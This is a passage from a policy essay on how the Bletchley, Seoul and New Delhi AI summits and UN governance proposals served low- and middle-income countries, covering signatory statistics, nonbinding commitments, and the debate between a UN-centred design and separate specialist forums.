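| Lower-middle | India, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Ukraine | 5 |
| Low | Rwanda | 1 |

Ten of the 28 signatories (36%) were LMICs, though LMICs make up about three-fifths of the economies on the World Bank's list. Rwanda was the only one of 26 low-income countries to sign. The ten LMICs had about 3.9 billion inhabitants, more than half the population of all LMICs. But nearly three-quarters of those 3.9 billion people lived in China and India, and China builds frontier AI itself. Almost no countries that were both small and poor signed.

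A smaller group of governments backed a commitment on testing models before release, separate from the Bletchley Declaration. The Carnegie Endowment describes Brazil, India and Indonesia as having signed the testing commitment, but the governments that backed it were the EU and ten high-income countries.

### What the two declarations offer

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and gave developers a particular responsibility for testing them. They also said that they "welcome" policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, without promising money or making anyone responsible for providing that help. Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) notes that Britain separately announced an £80 million AI for Development programme at the summit. Britain funded it with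 Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners.

Many more countries took part in New Delhi, with delegates from over 100 according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists seven working groups, on subjects including human capital, inclusion and wider access to AI resources. In the declaration, governments took note of several voluntary schemes, including a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which concerns access to basic AI resources, and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks.

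Some AI companies made separate commitments in New Delhi. One was to evaluate their models in more languages. Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* calls this commitment the first of its kind, though nonbinding. Another commitment was to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI. Björkegren has asked AI companies for something similar, but he also wants separate statistics for the poorest users.

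Neither declaration is binding. A government has no body to complain to if it gets no computing power or if a model still fails in its country's main language. LMICs received more offers in New Delhi than at Bletchley, but no new rights.

### From safety to impact

The change of theme addressed a real complaint. Chatham House had urged the Seoul summit to look beyond its "narrow but important focus on safety", and Chia had also wanted the conversation to go beyond safety. The New Delhi summit took up skills, languages and infrastructure, which CGD's researchers write about.

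But "impact" also suited countries and companies with AI to sell. The United States used the summit to promote its AI exports programme, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes as a way for partners to build "sovereign" capabilities on American chips, cloud services and models. The Ash Center's *India the Olympics of AI* objects that speakers called the spread of AI tools "democratization", as though access to a product were the same as democracy. Poor countries may also struggle to tell good products from bad ones. At CGD's October 2025 event, Gabriel Demombynes of the World Bank said companies were bombarding health and education officials with AI pitches that the officials found extremely hard to judge.

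When the summits shifted their focus to impact, LMICs lost some attention to safety but no enforceable protections, because the earlier summits hadn't created any. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* (2026) notes that the declaration omitted the word "inclusivity" and that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" was renamed. The New Delhi commitments also didn't add a way to enforce the safety promises that companies had made at Seoul.

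Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* disputes the idea that attention to safety slows adoption in poorer countries. The argument is convincing for everyday products. Nonsensical medical advice endangers people and gives them a reason to stop using a chatbot, so testing in local languages helps with both safety and adoption. But testing a model's Yoruba won't reveal whether it can help criminals attack a hospital's computers in Lagos, which Nigeria also needs to know. The summits' turn to impact served LMICs where it added to the safety agenda, but replacing parts of that agenda harmed them.

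### One UN forum or many separate ones

The number of meetings is a barrier for a ministry with only two or three people working on AI. Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* cites a count of some 450 AI governance initiatives. The South Centre (2025) quotes a UN roadmap on how the lack of "a common entry point" makes it especially hard for developing countries with small budgets and little expertise to be heard. This is the best argument for the UN-centred design the South Centre prefers, because every member state already has a seat at the UN.

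Kerry and colleagues would instead keep the separate forums and bring more countries into them. If one forum reaches a deadlock, the others can carry on, and specialist bodies already write technical standards that diplomats in the General Assembly couldn't. The drawback is that somebody has to pay for engineers from countries such as Ghana to attend years of standards meetings. Without that money, the same 118 countries could be missing again.

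The two sides are closer than they look. According to Brookings, the UN's own Advisory Body called for an "agile" and networked approach in its interim report, while Kerry and colleagues want LMICs to take part when experts write standards. CGD's data roundtable leaned towards the South Centre's position, since its summary attributes part of LMICs' difficulty to the lack of a systematic global approach. But the roundtable was about data, and CGD's researchers don't seem to have chosen between the two designs for AI.

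Relying on the UN alone would give every country a seat in institutions that have little power. A sensible compromise would let any government use the UN to learn what others are planning and object to it, and leave testing and technical standards to specialist bodies. LMICs would need money for staff and travel to take part in those bodies, but far less than the $3 billion Guterres requested.
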